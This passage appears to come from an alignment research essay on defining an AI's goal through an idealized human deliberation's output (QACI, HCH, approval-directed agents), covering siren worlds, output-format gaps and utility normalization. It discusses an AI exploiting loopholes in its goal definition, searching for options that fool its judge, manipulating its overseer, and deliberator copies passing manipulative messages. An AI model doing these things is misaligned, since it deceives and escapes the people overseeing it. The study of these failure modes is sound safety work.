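If the goal is for the simulated civilization to live its life, the procedure needs no stopping rule or output channel, because the outer AI achieves its goal by running the program. If the simulated researchers are supposed to return a goal for the outside world, the procedure needs both and lacks them. One commenter objected that nobody knew what type of object such a goal should be, so the researchers would have no agreed format to write it in. Running the civilization for its own sake is also risky, because its inhabitants might build a dangerous AI inside their world.

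### Why nobody can check every program

A designer would like to inspect Ann's program before the outer AI runs it, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits what inspection can establish. For any property that concerns what programs compute, not how they are written, and that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints LAUNCH. Take any program M and write a new program with two steps:

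1. Run M with its printing turned off.
2. Print LAUNCH.

The new program prints LAUNCH if M halts and prints nothing if M runs forever. The checker could therefore determine, for any M, whether M halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. The definition could require Ann to submit a formal proof with her code, and a computer can check the proof mechanically. For instance, she could prove that her scoring program always returns a number between 0 and 1 within a billion steps. The designer could instead skip the proof and wrap her program in code that stops it after a billion steps and changes any invalid result to 0.

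The wrapper works because the outer AI takes only a number from a scoring program. A replacement affects the world through everything it does, so the designer would have to specify in advance which of its actions are acceptable. No one can write "does only good things" in a formal language, and a designer who could would have little need for Ann. For replacements, the lack of a statement to prove is therefore a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

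### Trusting a smarter successor

Even Ann may be unable to predict her program's actions in detail. If she writes a replacement that plans much better than she does, she would have to plan equally well to work out what it will do. But she may still have good grounds for expecting it to succeed, just as a weak chess player who can't predict a strong program's moves can still be sure that it will win.

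The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the CEV essay as the Singularity Institute, calls this problem "Vingean reflection" in its research agenda, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The agenda calls for a theory of how an agent can reason abstractly about a smarter successor and come to trust it for good reasons. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 essay that keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but in 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this.

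If an AI acts only when it can prove, in some formal system S, that the action is safe, it will have trouble approving a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine the successor's actions one at a time, so it needs the general principle that whatever S proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, if S can prove "if S proves X, then X is true", S can already prove X. A system that could prove the principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than S, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor, and so on.

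Part of the difficulty goes away if the AI doesn't require certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They proved that a reasoner using this method comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, supposing that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more.

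The theorem describes long-run behavior and doesn't establish how soon the trust becomes reliable. It also covers only beliefs, and a successor could have excellent beliefs but bad goals. Ann's position is harder still because her replacement may work on quite different principles from the mind that wrote it.

She could avoid the problem by not writing a successor. A commenter on Leake's dialogue made a similar suggestion for QACI's AI, arguing that to build a better AI it would first have to solve several hard problems, including how to stay stable while improving itself. Ending the immediate danger with the abilities it already had, and leaving the remaining problems to people, seemed much easier to the commenter. But QACI's AI halts after one action, so something it leaves behind has to do any work that takes longer.

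## Should the deliberation return only a verdict or an answer to a question?

Ann could return much less than a program. The outer AI could describe one action and ask whether she approves, so that RESULT holds a single word. Or she could rate the action, say which of two actions is better, or answer one question in ordinary language. The goal would then consist of many short deliberations, one for each question, and somebody would have to choose the questions.

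Philosophers were arguing about what an idealized judge should return long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Approval from an ideal observer

An ideal observer theory defines right and wrong by the reactions of an imaginary judge. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence of one in 1952. In a simple version, an action is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that the observer's approval makes the action right, rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. Some versions require the observer to know everything, and others only everything relevant to the case.

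Critics object that people can't take up such a viewpoint or even guess what it would reveal. In a discussion of David Hume's ethics, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord adds that an omniscient judge would react to subtle, long-term effects that nobody else can see. People's guesses would differ, so they would have no common standard. An outer AI that has to predict Ann's verdict is in a similar position.

Kawall answers that predicting a reaction doesn't require sharing the viewpoint behind it. We can learn how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves. We can also be confident that an ideal observer would disapprove of torture, and explain why. We can't be certain, but most philosophers no longer think knowledge requires certainty. Kawall sets aside strange cases, such as an observer whose view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, because nobody has given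 a reason to expect them.

This is a good defence of moral knowledge in ordinary life, where people mostly judge familiar kinds of action. But an AI that searches millions of actions for the one with the most approval has no reason to consider only familiar kinds.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Ideal advisor theories replace the imaginary judge with an improved version of the person whose good or choices are in question. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for someone is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Michael Smith gives a related account of what people have reason to do.

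Advice can differ from what the advisor would do herself. Suppose Ann is hungry in a wood full of mushrooms, some of them poisonous. An idealized, fully informed Ann would pick the safe ones and eat them. But she would advise the actual Ann, who can't tell them apart, to leave them all alone. If the definition requires the outer AI to do what the idealized Ann would do, the AI may copy an action that only makes sense with her knowledge. She should instead be asked what she would want the AI to do, given its limited knowledge.

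David Sobel criticized accounts of this kind in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). The advisor has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside, and one mind may be unable to hold all that knowledge. If she tries the lives one after another, the early ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers great luxury can't find out how a simple life feels to a person who has known nothing else. Erasing her memory after each life avoids this, but eventually she has to remember all the lives at once, and she may not weigh them well. She might also come to see ordinary human life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

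A designer can reduce the first difficulty by asking only for a comparison of two actions. Ann then needs to understand the few lives those actions would affect, not every life she might have led. This doesn't help with the last difficulty, because even learning a little could change how much she cares about her former self.

By 2009 Sobel was defending idealization against another critic, David Enoch. Enoch's example is a watch. We charge its battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a defect. Enoch therefore asked why we should idealize a person's desires at all if they determine what is good for her.

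Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives Ann a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to know her favourite ice cream should cleanse her palate between flavours, even though only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite. This gives a designer a good reason to inform Ann about her options, but much less support for a century of reflection that changes her in other ways.

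### How the outer AI would use each output

| What Ann returns | What she is asked | What the outer AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval | "Do you approve of this action?" | Takes the action most likely to get a yes |
| A rating | "How good is this action, from 0 to 1?" | Takes the action with the highest expected rating |
| A comparison | "Which of these two is better?" | Keeps the winner and compares it with the next option |
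| A reply | One question, fixed in advance | Does what the reply recommends |

If the deliberation returns only a yes or no, the AI can end up choosing a safe action over a much more valuable one. Suppose the AI picks whatever Ann is most likely to approve of. If she would approve of doing nothing with probability 0.99 and of a vaccination campaign with probability 0.95, the AI does nothing, however many lives the campaign would save.

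Ratings can express how much is at stake, but only if Ann uses the scale properly. Christiano gives the example of an AI that is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The AI thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its judge knows for certain whether it will. If Ann is the judge and rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI drives across. If she instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one and 0.995 to the detour, the crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the AI takes the detour because its rating is higher.

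When the AI compares options two at a time, the order of the comparisons can determine the result. Suppose Ann prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the AI compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A. The option introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

A reply to a fixed question takes that power away from the outer AI. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a function J that returns the right answer to any question. The machine computes J("What should the machine do?") and does what J returns. The designer writes the question, as in QACI, and Ann has to think of the options herself. In the other three formats, the options come from the outer AI or from a list in the definition.

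### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano proposed approval as an alternative to giving an AI a goal in the usual sense. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its human overseer would rate highest if she considered it at length. His *Indirect decision theory* scores actions in the same way, but the overseer's deliberation is much more modest than the one used there.

Ann is less likely to change her priorities in a few hours at her own desk than in the strange surroundings of the 2012 proposal, and her judgement is easier to predict. Christiano expected people to start with a weak AI and an ordinary overseer. He expected each overseer to approve a more capable successor.

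Its overseer's understanding limits how well the agent can do. If it plays chess, it makes the moves Ann thinks are good, which may not be the winning ones. In return, Christiano expected it to fail gracefully. If Ann is apathetic and glances at each proposal, the agent behaves carelessly, and people soon notice. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake. If Ann would approve of the agent shutting down when people tell it to, it shuts down, even if it believes it would be more useful running.

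One commenter doubted that the agent should be able to change its own overseer. Someone who manipulates Ann into handing over her role needs to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants to influence her ratings has to keep manipulating her.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* distinguishes this idea from Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the methods Christiano hoped would make it work. Those methods were supposed to strengthen the AI and its overseer together. A reader can doubt them and still think approval is a good output, but then needs another way to give Ann enough help to judge a capable AI.

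### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's best-known answer is to let Ann consult copies of herself. *Implementing our considered judgment* notes that the answer to one question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the crew's competence, which in turn depends on each member. So Ann spends a few days on the main question and can look up the considered answers to any related questions she thinks of.

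Christiano later called this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, Ann has a machine that answers each question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. The copy of Ann that answers her questions can therefore consult another copy, who can consult another. In 2016 Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

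One problem is that the definition may not determine an answer. If Ann passes every question on to her copy unchanged, the definition requires only that their answers match, so both "yes" and "no" satisfy it. If she gives the opposite of her copy's answer, no answer satisfies it. Christiano agreed that HCH can have several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and he didn't want to rely on a method happening to find a good one.

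Ann can prevent this by passing on only questions that are smaller than her own, as long as questions can't keep getting smaller forever. To prove a theorem, she might ask for proofs of three lemmas, and each copy might ask for proofs of simpler ones, until the lemmas are simple enough for a copy to prove without help.

A budget ends the recursion even if Ann is careless, because a copy with no budget left has to answer alone. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of such schemes by the research organization Ought, each person has 15 minutes and a limit on the total number of calls to other people. When Ann asks a sub-question, she decides how much of her budget it may use. If she has 100 calls and allows 40 for a sub-question that uses 25, she has 75 left. As with any fixed limit, the size of the budget may change the answer.

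Even a shallow tree can contain a lot of work. If each person has one day and can ask ten sub-questions, a tree with ten levels contains 1,111,111,111 copies, who together do about three million years of work. One participant in the discussion of HCH guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, but another pointed out that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day.

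Whether that much work is useful depends on what the copies may pass to each other. In the simplest version, they pass only short texts, so no copy can receive a list of a million items to sort. Ought therefore adds pointers, which are labels for pieces of data. A copy can forward a pointer to a book without opening it, or open it and read one page.

In a version called strong HCH, copies can also pass along pointers to other copies and send follow-up questions. A pointer refers to a copy at one moment, so Ann can return to that moment and ask something different. One critic noticed that she could also keep questioning the same copy indefinitely. The tree would then contain one person thinking for a very long time, which short sessions were meant to avoid.

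As with QACI's notes, the ideas that spread may simply be the most persuasive ones. A copy deep in the tree might ignore her task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument, and each level may repeat it to the one above. The lowest level of the tree above has a billion copies. If one in a million of them sends such a message, eight further copies must repeat each of the 1,000 messages for it to reach the top. If each copy repeats the message half the time, about four arrive. If each repeats it a fifth of the time, the chance that even one arrives is about 0.3%.

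Ought suggests turning the whole tree into data that the copies can inspect for such failures. But each copy still sees only a small part of it, and Ought acknowledges that understanding a large computation this way would be difficult.

### Siren worlds

HCH might make Ann a better judge, but the outer AI still searches for the option that gets her best verdict. Armstrong's main objection to this kind of search is that the option with the best verdict may not be the best option.

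He first imagines an evil AI that people have confined very well. It can only propose future worlds, which it must describe and implement honestly. Its best strategy is to design a "siren world", which seems irresistible to anyone who inspects it but hides terrible suffering where no inspector will look. The world might seem strange at first, then gradually confirm the inspector's half-formed ideas about a good life, until the inspector takes every doubt as further evidence in its favour.

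If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will find it, even if no evil AI or anyone else designed it. Armstrong said that Christiano's 2012 proposal inspired the idea. He also described "marketing worlds", which contain no deliberately hidden evil but seem as good as possible. A world of puppets that spend all day proving to imaginary inspectors that they are happy could score higher than a really happy world, where people don't spend their time that way.

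Even honest mistakes become a problem when the AI selects the option with the highest rating. Suppose Ann rates a million equally good options, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. She is as likely to overrate any particular option as to underrate it, but the AI selects the one she overrates most. On average, that option's rating is too high by about 4.9 standard deviations of her errors.

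This does no harm in itself, because the options are equally good. Searching can even help when they differ. Suppose their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same spread as Ann's errors. Half of the winner's apparent advantage is then real, so the best-rated of a million options has an average quality of 3.4, compared with 0 for an option picked at random.

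Now suppose that one option in a billion is a siren, with a quality of −100, which always gets the highest rating:

| Options searched | Winner's average quality without sirens | Chance of meeting a siren | Winner's average quality with sirens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 4.3 | 63% | −62 |

A commenter objected to Armstrong that a highly rated world isn't necessarily less likely to be good than a random one. The first two rows support the commenter. Armstrong replied that what matters is whether the search includes a siren at all, and the last row shows why. Kawall could reasonably ignore strange cases because nobody was looking for them, but a large enough search will find them.

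### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Armstrong suggested choosing at random among the worlds people would find acceptable, and a commenter suggested taking the first acceptable one. In the example above, if Ann accepts the first option she rates above 3, she looks at about 59 options on average and has about a 6 in 100 million chance of accepting a siren. But the average quality of the option she accepts is only about 1.8, roughly half of what a search through a million would give.

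Armstrong also suggested limiting the options to realistic ones. If people have 25 important yes-or-no decisions to make, there are 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible combinations. He thought such a small set was unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switches on an AI that is looking for the best verdict. A designer who relies on this has to guess how rare sirens are without having seen one.

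The AI can also ask about one action at a time instead of a whole plan. With 1,000 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 10^30 plans, but Ann would judge only 10,000 actions along the way. But a harmful plan may consist of ten steps that each look harmless.

### Judging how the AI found the option

Christiano wanted Ann to approve of the AI's reasoning as well as its actions. If the AI proposes to look for descriptions that will make her say yes, she can reject the search before it finds any. An AI that reasoned only in ways she approved of wouldn't try to exploit her mistakes, because she would reject that too.

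But Ann can't approve every step. A computer has to move data around even to work out what she would say, so at some point it must follow instructions she hasn't judged. A commenter thought the proposal only moved her errors down a level. Ideally Ann would be smarter than the process that suggests the options, but even a stupid process will suggest something that fools her if it runs for long enough.

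Kosoy doubted that the process should matter so much. A plan to build a paperclip maximizer is bad because it would kill everyone, regardless of who suggested or approved it. Christiano agreed that people judge plans mostly by their consequences. But the process is still useful evidence when Ann can't see all the consequences. An option found by searching for something she would approve deserves more suspicion than one proposed by an engineer trying to cure a disease.

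### Letting the judge say "undecided"

Ann might also be harder to fool if she could answer "undecided" as well as yes or no. The designer could ask two separate groups and return "undecided" whenever they disagree. Suppose each group wrongly approves 1% of bad options and correctly approves 90% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. Out of a million bad options, one group alone would approve 10,000, and both would approve only about 100. They would also return "undecided" on 18% of the good ones. Those 100 bad options are still dangerous if the AI is looking for them, and there would be more if the groups tended to make the same mistakes.

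The definition has to specify what the AI does with an "undecided" verdict. Suppose option X has a 10% chance of approval and a 90% chance of "undecided", while option Y has a 95% chance of approval and a 5% chance of disapproval. An AI that ignores undecided verdicts chooses X, because all of X's remaining verdicts are approvals, while an AI that counts "undecided" as a failure to approve chooses Y. If the AI treats "undecided" as a prohibition, the definition also has to specify what it does when every option, including doing nothing, is undecided.

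A siren world is also the kind of option least likely to leave Ann undecided, because it removes her doubts. She could decide beforehand to return "undecided" on any option that changes her idea of what is good as she inspects it. This would protect her from the world that Armstrong describes, but she would also have to turn down a better world that had changed her idea by teaching her something true.

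## What goes wrong when the output format is not fully defined?

Ann's only output is the string of symbols in RESULT. The output format specifies what kind of object the string must describe and how she must write the description. An incomplete format can make the goal meaningless or exploitable. A goal is meaningless if no value follows from the definition, for instance because RESULT is empty and no rule covers empty files. It is exploitable if the definition gives a value that nobody intended and that the outer AI can easily make high.

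A running program always does something, so a gap in the definition that is meaningless on paper can become exploitable in software. Whatever the program does with an unexpected output determines the outer AI's goal in that case, even if the designer never considered it. For example, when converting empty text to a number, JavaScript returns 0 and Python stops with an error. But Python accepts the word "infinity", which it converts to an infinite value, and "nan", short for "not a number". This value is neither larger nor smaller than any number. If a list contains it, Python's search for the largest item can give different answers depending on the order of the items.

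### Empty and unreadable files

If the decoding rule takes the first number in the file and Ann writes "I compared 3 drafts and recommend 0.4", U is set to 3 instead of 0.4. Even a bare number can be ambiguous, since "1,250" means one and a quarter in Germany and twelve hundred and fifty in the United States.

The usual fix is to require a strict format and use a default value if the file doesn't match it. For example, the file must contain a 0, a decimal point and then exactly 20 digits, and anything else counts as unreadable. But then if Ann types "0.8" and forgets the other 19 digits, a century of work is lost, so her terminal should check the file before it accepts DONE.

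A designer could instead choose a format that makes every string valid, for example by reading the whole file as one binary fraction. This removes the undefined cases, but random noise is then also read as a valid number. It is safer to make Ann write her number twice and accept it only if the copies match. Two random strings of 20 digits match with probability 1 in 10^20, and a half-finished edit to one copy makes the file invalid instead of changing the goal.

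The rules for handling invalid answers can also have gaps. QACI rescales the weights of the valid candidate answers, which would require dividing by 0 if no candidate were valid. Leake and Persson therefore add a special case in which every weight stays at 0.

A readable file can also fail to give a score. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a forum essay, describes a function that gives you 10 if you press a button on any day and −10 if you never do. A program can score a history by checking each day for a press, but if nobody ever presses the button, it searches forever. The designer could stop the search after a billion days and return −10, but the program would then give the wrong score to a history in which the button is first pressed the following day.

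### A sentence with no rule for interpreting it

If RESULT contains the sentence "reduce suffering first", an AI that maximizes a number has nothing to maximize. The designer might add a rule that scores each action by a language model's estimate of the probability that the action fits the sentence. This gives the AI a defined goal, but an exploitable one, because the AI will look for actions that the language model misjudges. The language model's interpretation also determines whether "first" means before other tasks or regardless of the harm to them.

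Words such as "we" and "here" can be misread because their meaning depends on who uses them and where. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* asked what would happen if the deliberators concluded that egoism was the right morality. They might then make the AI value the simulated people instead of the people outside the simulation. Even without egoism, if Ann writes "we should be free" and means humanity, an AI could take "we" to mean the population of her simulated world.

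The designer can leave the interpretation to people by asking Ann for a program, or by starting a short deliberation for each action, where someone reads the sentence and returns a rating. For words like "we", the format could require a description that picks out the same people inside and outside the deliberation, such as "the species of the person whose brain data defines H".

### Outcomes described in foreign terms

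A utility function can be complete in its own terms and still not apply to the outer AI's model of the world. Suppose Ann learned her physics from Newton and gives a high score to any future in which a city stores 1,000 tonnes of grain. The AI's model uses special relativity, where "mass" could mean rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, or relativistic mass, which is twice the rest mass at about 87% of the speed of light. On the second reading, grain with a rest mass of 500 tonnes meets the requirement if it moves at that speed.

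The function is meaningless to the AI if the definition includes no translation, and exploitable if the translation is bad. A term with no counterpart can also make the goal trivial. Suppose Ann wants homes to be free of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in. An AI that treats anything without a counterpart as absent gets a perfect score without doing anything.

Armstrong has worked on the general problem of extending a concept sensibly to different situations, which he calls "concept extrapolation". The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) uses as examples the change in the meaning of "mass" and a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread that might or might not be a hot dog. A designer without a general solution can avoid the translation by asking for scores for actions, such as 1,000-bit messages, instead of outcomes.

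### Outputs that refer to themselves

Ann may know how the designer defined U, so she could mention U in her answer. If the format allows equations, she could write U = U + 1, which has no solution, or U = U, which every number satisfies.

| Ann's answer | Numbers that satisfy it | What the outer AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| U = U + 1 | None | No goal |
| U = U | All | No goal, unless it may choose the number |
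| U = U² | 0 and 1 | Two possible values |
| U = (U + 1)/2 | 1 | A perfect score whatever it does |
| U = (U + c)/2 | c | The goal of making c high |

If c is the fraction of sick people whom the AI cures, the last equation is a roundabout way of writing a sensible goal. So a ban on all self-reference would be stricter than necessary. But U = U is dangerous if the software accepts any number that satisfies the equation, because an AI that can choose the number will choose the highest.

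Limiting the range of U can make matters worse. Suppose the designer wants U to lie between 0 and 1 and changes any larger number to 1. Ann's first equation then becomes "U is the smaller of 1 and U + 1", whose only solution is 1. U had no value without the limit, but now it is at its maximum, so the AI has achieved its goal before it starts.

Accepting only programs avoids these puzzles. To calculate U + 1, a computer first has to calculate U, which means running Ann's program again, and so on. The program never halts, so the default value applies. The same is true of a program for U = U. Forbidding the letter U isn't enough, because Ann could copy out the whole definition instead. If a QACI user mistakenly calls the procedure again with the original question and evaluates the reply, the answer depends on itself.

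### One enormous number

When Christiano said his process would output a number, a participant in the discussion asked "what kind of number is that?" and doubted that a real number would be enough. Whether the number has a limit also matters.

Suppose action A cures a disease and has a utility of 1. Action B is useless and almost certainly has a utility of 0, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the deliberators would give it 10^12, perhaps because of a typing error in an exponent. That chance adds 10^−6 × 10^12 = 10^6 to B's expected utility, so the AI chooses B. If all outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the same chance adds at most one millionth, and the AI chooses A.

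Without a limit on the size of utilities, there may also be no finite expected utility to compare. Suppose B has a 1/2 chance of a utility of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to B's expected utility, so the total is not finite.

The same distinction comes up in the philosophical debate about how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. One popular rule is to maximize expected value across the theories, weighting each by its probability. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two problems with this rule. In "swamping", a theory that is almost certainly false determines the choice because it assigns very large finite values. A goal open to swamping is exploitable, in the terms used here. The other problem arises when one theory gives an option infinite value and another gives it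 negative infinite value. The total is then undefined, so a goal with this problem is meaningless rather than exploitable.

Limiting the range only prevents one possible result of the deliberation from outweighing the others. It doesn't help if the function Ann returns is extreme. She could give an ordinary good outcome 10^−12 and a fantastic one 1, both within the limits. An AI that knew this was her function would choose a one-in-a-million chance of the fantastic outcome over the certainty of the ordinary one.

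### Functions on different scales

Even modest finite numbers cause trouble if the possible results use different scales. Suppose the AI is evenly unsure whether the deliberation returns a function scaled from 0 to 1 or another scaled from 0 to 1,000:

| | First function (0 to 1) | Second function (0 to 1,000) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 500 | 250.5 |
| Action B | 0 | 502 | 251 |

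The AI chooses B, although B has the lowest possible score under the first function and the other action has the highest. B's advantage under the second function is only 0.2% of that function's scale. The first function can affect the choice only when the two actions' scores under the second are within 1 point of each other. If those scores are independent and spread evenly over the second function's scale, this happens about 0.2% of the time.

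Rescaling the second function to run from 0 to 1 would reverse the AI's choice without changing the preferences the function expresses. A utility function has no natural unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone don't give meaning to the claim that the difference between the two drinks is twice as great for Alice as for Bob.

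Moral theories have the same problem. Makins imagines a lottery winner who can give money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. The winner gives 40% probability to an impartial theory that values these options at 1,000 and 10, and 60% to a family-centred theory that values them at 40 and 60. The expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. Multiplying the family-centred theory's values by 100 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but the expected values become 2,800 and 3,604, so the money goes to the family. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. Two theories may also measure different things, such as welfare and rights, with no common unit, which he calls the Reference Problem.

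### Putting the functions on one scale

Normalization means rescaling each function by a fixed rule before averaging. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines two simple rules, max-min and max-mean. Both set a function's highest value to 1, but max-min sets its lowest value to 0 and max-mean sets its average to 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue instead for equalizing the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. They think this is the most plausible way to give every person or theory "equal say".

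An invented case with 100 options shows that the choice of rule matters. A narrow function gives 1 to option X and 0 to the other 99. A broad function gives 1 to 50 options, including Y, and 0 to the other 50, including X. The AI assigns equal probability to the two functions.

| Rule | Gap between X and Y in the narrow function | Gap in the broad function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 1 | 1 | Tie |
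| Max-mean | 1.01 | 2 | Y |
| Equal variance | 10.05 | 2 | X |

These rules rescale each function separately. Others set the scale using all the functions together, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions in this group. The same post lists limits on every such method. If a method never picks an option that every function rates below some alternative, and doesn't let one function decide everything, then irrelevant options can affect its choice and people can gain by lying to it.

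Irrelevant options can change the choice in the example above. If the narrow function has a probability of 60%, the broad one 40%, and the AI uses max-mean, it chooses Y. Adding 900 options that both functions rate at 0 lowers the broad function's average from 0.5 to 0.05 and shrinks its gap from 2 to 1.05, so the AI chooses X instead.

If several groups of deliberators each return a function and the functions are added together, a group can gain by lying about its own. Suppose the first group rates options A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second rates them at 0.2, 1 and 0. B wins by 1.9 to 1.2. If the first group pretends that B is worth 0, A wins by 1.2 to 1. Another forum post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, lists as a desirable property of a method that everyone should want to submit their true function, but doesn't show that its own method has this property.

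Makins thinks we should ask how much a person would want each option, supposing that a given theory was true, instead of taking the numbers from the theories. One person's desires then provide a common scale, even for a theory like the Ten Commandments that assigns no numbers. (For theories without suitable numbers, *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020, uses other methods, such as treating the choice as a vote.) The philosopher Richard Bradley objects that a supposition is a standpoint from which to evaluate options, so comparing desires across suppositions is confused. Makins replies that nobody has trouble comparing probabilities across suppositions.

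This works well if Ann ends the deliberation undecided between two theories, since she can weigh them herself and return one function. It doesn't help an outer AI that is unsure which function she will return. The Ann who settles on the first function and the Ann who settles on the second belong to different possible outcomes, so they can't agree on a common scale. The designer has to choose the rule for putting their functions on one.

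QACI restricts every scoring function to the range from 0 to 1 and, in one tentative version, averages them. The restriction doesn't normalize how much of that range each function uses, so a user who cautiously gives every action a score between 0.500 and 0.501 has only a thousandth of the influence of one who uses the whole range. The other version Leake and Persson consider replaces the average with a method called Rose bargaining, to make it harder for threats to influence the result.

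### What the repairs decide in advance

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that technical choices hide value judgements. This objection also applies to output formats, but more to some parts of them than others. For example, it makes no moral difference whether Ann writes 0.8 or 4/5.

If the list of options is finite, the designer can rescale the utilities to fit between 0 and 1 without changing any preferences, including preferences between gambles. To do this, the designer subtracts the lowest utility from each one and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. If the list is infinite, limiting the range excludes some views, such as the view that every happy life adds the same amount to the score, however many there are. If each life adds 10^−10, 10 billion lives reach the maximum of 1, and the next life adds nothing.

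The designer could instead compress each number x to x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, but this changes how gambles compare with certain outcomes. Before the compression, a 50% chance of 3 is worth 1.5, which is better than a certain 1. Afterwards, the gamble is worth 0.375 and the certain 1 is worth 0.5.

A strict output format also rules out some answers. If the format accepts only numbers, a deliberator who concludes that certain acts are simply forbidden has to give them a numerical value. If the theorems Eckersley discusses are right, requiring a complete ranking forces her to give up at least one plausible principle. Choosing default values also requires a judgement, because they determine what the AI should do when nobody has told it what is good.

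These judgements are a reason to keep the format as undemanding as possible, but I don't think they justify leaving it unfinished, since the software will determine whatever is left undefined anyway.

### Could the deliberators choose the format?

The designer has to give the outer AI some rule for reading RESULT, even though Ann will understand the options better than the designer does. If Ann began RESULT with an explanation of how to read the rest, the outer AI would still need a rule for reading the explanation. For example, the string "10" is ten in decimal and two in binary, and the note "this is binary" helps only a reader who already has a rule for English. Any instructions she added for reading the note would need a rule too. For any string and any value, some decoding rule turns the string into that value, so the string alone doesn't determine a value.

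The designer can stop the regress with one fixed rule that specifies a programming language and defines the result as the output of the program in RESULT. Ann can then invent any notation she likes and include a program that translates it. Some compressed files similarly contain the software that unpacks them.

Her program must still end with an output the outer AI can use. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* argued that the designer has to understand from the start how the AI will use the output, because nobody can stop the AI later to change this. The same comment warned against insisting on a real-valued utility function, since we might not yet know what kind of thing human values are. Christiano replied that even a single number could control the AI in detail, for example by rewarding it for replacing itself with a quite different sort of agent. If he is right, a narrow format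 can still lead to a result that the designer could not have written down. But the designer then relies on the AI to respond to the number as the deliberators expect, and using a single number again creates the risk that the AI will influence the deliberators.

### A minimal specification

The following rules close the gaps described above for an outer AI that sends one message and then stops. The numbers are only examples.

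1. An action is a message of exactly 1,000 bits.
2. RESULT must contain one program in a specified version of a specified language, and nothing else. The program's only input is an action.
3. The definition runs the program on each action for at most 10^15 steps. If it prints a whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and halts, that number is the action's raw score. Otherwise the raw score is 0.
4. The final score is the raw score minus the lowest raw score, divided by the difference between the highest and the lowest. If there is no difference, every action scores 0.
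5. If the deliberation never stops or RESULT breaks rule 2, every action scores 0.
6. The outer AI sends the message with the highest expected score. If several tie for the highest, it sends 1,000 zeros, which people agree to treat as a blank.

An empty file or an English sentence falls under rule 5. A program that tries to calculate its own score and add 1 runs out of steps, so every action gets a raw score of 0 and rule 4 makes them all tie. A program that prints 10^12 for an action gets 0 for that action. The values of both functions in the scale example would end up between 0 and 1. The AI doesn't have to translate Ann's physics into its own, because the program scores messages.

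The specification assumes that the AI can find RESULT and assign sensible probabilities to its possible contents. It also assumes that Ann can work out what a message would do, that a complete ranking of messages can express what she values, and that her program is good as well as valid.

Rule 4 also unintentionally favors some conclusions. Suppose one possible program gives 0 to a message that would cause a catastrophe, 999,000 to the blank and 1,000,000 to the best message. After rescaling, the best message and the blank differ by only 0.001. A second program that ignores the catastrophe might give the blank 1,000,000 and the first program's best message 0, a difference of 1. If the AI considers the two programs equally likely, the second decides between these two messages, because almost all of the first program's scale separates the catastrophic message from the other two. Equalizing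 the variance would change how much influence each program has, but the designer would have to choose that rule, too, before knowing what the deliberators think about catastrophes.

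## How is the output located, and who else could control it?

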